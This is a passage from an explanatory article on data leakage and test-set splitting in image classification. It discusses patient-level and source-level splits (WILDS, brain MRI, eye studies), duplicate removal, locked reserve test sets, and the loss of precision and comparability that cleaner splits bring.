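Comparing two splits can mislead, however, because each split also changes which images are in the test set. Two studies from November 2026 address this differently. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) applies both kinds of split to the same 3,064 slices and matches the number of images per class in each part, but still cautions that the difference in results is not purely an effect of patient identity. The eye study comes closer to isolating the leak. It trains one model on each split and scores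 both on the same two groups of test images: eyes whose partner eye was in training, and eyes of patients who were in neither model's training data.

### New cameras, hospitals and years

A group split can also follow the way people will use a model. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with the help of experts in each field and split them this way. In the three already mentioned, the test sets contain wildlife photographs from new cameras, Camelyon17 tissue samples from a new hospital, and satellite pictures from later years.

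The wildlife split is still random, but it selects cameras instead of photographs. Its score therefore estimates performance on other cameras from the same pool, with the statistical guarantee of a random split. Test sets made up of later years or a single hospital are not chosen at random, so that guarantee does not apply to them.

On the tissue samples, standard training gave 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new hospital. Results varied a lot between repeated training runs, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points. The 22.9-point difference may be partly due to harder samples at the new hospital, since the two scores come from different images.

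Koh and colleagues control for the difficulty of the test pictures where they have enough data. On the satellite pictures, they trained one model only on the early years and another on a mix of early and late years. They tested both on late pictures, so harder pictures cannot explain the gap between them. Accuracy in each model's worst region was 32.3% for the first and 48.6% for the second.

These gaps are not typical of new sources in general, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large drop in performance. They left out datasets where a change of source made little difference, such as street scenes from different places for self-driving cars.

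### A second test set under lock

Some researchers prefer to keep the random split and protect the test set from reuse. The benchmark's makers hold back a third set of images, separate from the training and test sets, and score published models on it only after years of competition. Comparing those scores with the scores on the original test set isolates adaptive overfitting, which comes from reusing the test set. The comparison cannot reveal copied images or a shared source, because these inflate both scores equally.

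The lost MNIST digits and Kaggle's final test sets come closest to this so far. The method needs a large reserve. A model with 95% accuracy can score about 0.6 points differently on two separate test sets of 10,000 images by chance alone, so a smaller amount of overfitting would not show up. The holder of the reserve now has to hide the images as well as the labels, since models trained on web crawls might otherwise have seen them. This is hard to do with photographs that came from the web.

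### When a separate collection is not separate

Collecting new test images, as Recht and colleagues did, separates the test from the old images only if the new set contains no copies or near-copies of them. The brain-scan audit tested its six networks on BDNeuro-MRI, a separately published set of 5,941 scans described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, but 71.8% of the scans were near-duplicates of images in the first collection.

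After removing those, the audit had 1,675 new scans. The six networks ranged from 77.6% to 95.0% on them, and 12 of the 15 pairs differed significantly, although no pair had differed significantly on the original test folder. The network with the best validation score, one pretrained on medical images and text, came last. This fits the evidence that rankings are least reliable when models were trained on different data and the new pictures come from another source.

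### Choosing what counts as a group

Each of these splits requires someone to decide which images belong together. A split that treats each eye as a separate object, for example, can put one of a patient's eyes in the training set and the other in the test set. Some studies of brain scans hold back later scans for testing. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) objects that the same patient can then appear in both sets, and splits by patient instead. It adds that many public datasets shift the dates to protect privacy, which rules out a consistent split by time.

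A split by patient is right for a clinic that will mostly see new people. If a clinic will follow the same patients for years, a split by date is closer to the real task, and having some of the same patients in the training and test data reflects how the model will be used.

The same question applies to websites in the hardware photographs. Lobandi and colleagues kept copies of a picture together, but different pictures from one web page could still fall on both sides of the split. Only four of the 9,761 scored test images came from a website with no labelled training image, and the researchers acknowledge that their test cannot measure accuracy on new sources. Removing the training images that shared a page with a test image lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

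### Changing the mix of test images

Dataset makers who have paid for labels are often reluctant to delete copies. In *Deep Learning Benchmarks and Datasets for Social Media Image Classification*, Alam, Ofli and colleagues (2020) divided photographs of disasters at random and then looked for test images with a copy in training. They found 5,593 and moved them into the training sets, where copies act as extra altered versions of a picture. These copies can be useful, since training on only one image per group in the hardware collection lowered the score by 1.1 points.

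But moving the copies changed the makeup of the disaster test set. In the largest task, models decide whether a picture is informative for aid workers. Informative pictures make up 52.5% of all 59,717 pictures but 40.3% of the final test set, probably because people repost dramatic pictures more often. A program that always answered "not informative" would be right on 47.5% of the collection and 59.7% of the test set. The test set also shrank from the planned 20% of the pictures to 14%.

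Drawing whole groups at random would have kept the mix closer to the original. Drawing one image per group, as in the hardware collection, gives a test set of distinct photographs, so a picture with many copies counts no more than a rare one.

### Wider intervals and lost comparisons

A cleaner test set is usually smaller, so its scores are less precise. On the 1,600 brain scans, a score of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 points either way. On the 773 clean scans, a score of 91% has an interval of about 2 points either way, which is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the six networks.

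Counting images also makes the score from a patient split seem more precise than it is. A fifth of the 233 patients is about 47 people with some 610 slices. If a model's mistakes on two slices from one patient had a correlation of 0.5, the 610 slices would carry about as much information as 86 independent ones. Researchers can recover some precision by dividing the patients into five parts and using each part once as the test set, as the November 2026 study of brain scans does. All 233 patients then count towards the score, but researchers must train every model five times.

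New splits also prevent direct comparison with earlier results. Alam and colleagues write that they could not compare their scores with previous ones because the splits differed. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) notes that in leukaemia detection, entrants in a 2019 challenge had modest scores, while later studies that split by image reported nearly perfect ones. It suggests that patient overlap may explain part of the apparent improvement.

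An official new split makes results comparable across later papers that use it. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), for example, still follows the official WILDS splits. The brain-scan audit kept the leaky test folder of an old benchmark so that its scores remain comparable, and also reported scores on the clean subset. Anyone who has saved a model's answers can rescore it on such a subset without retraining, whereas a new group split requires retraining every model.
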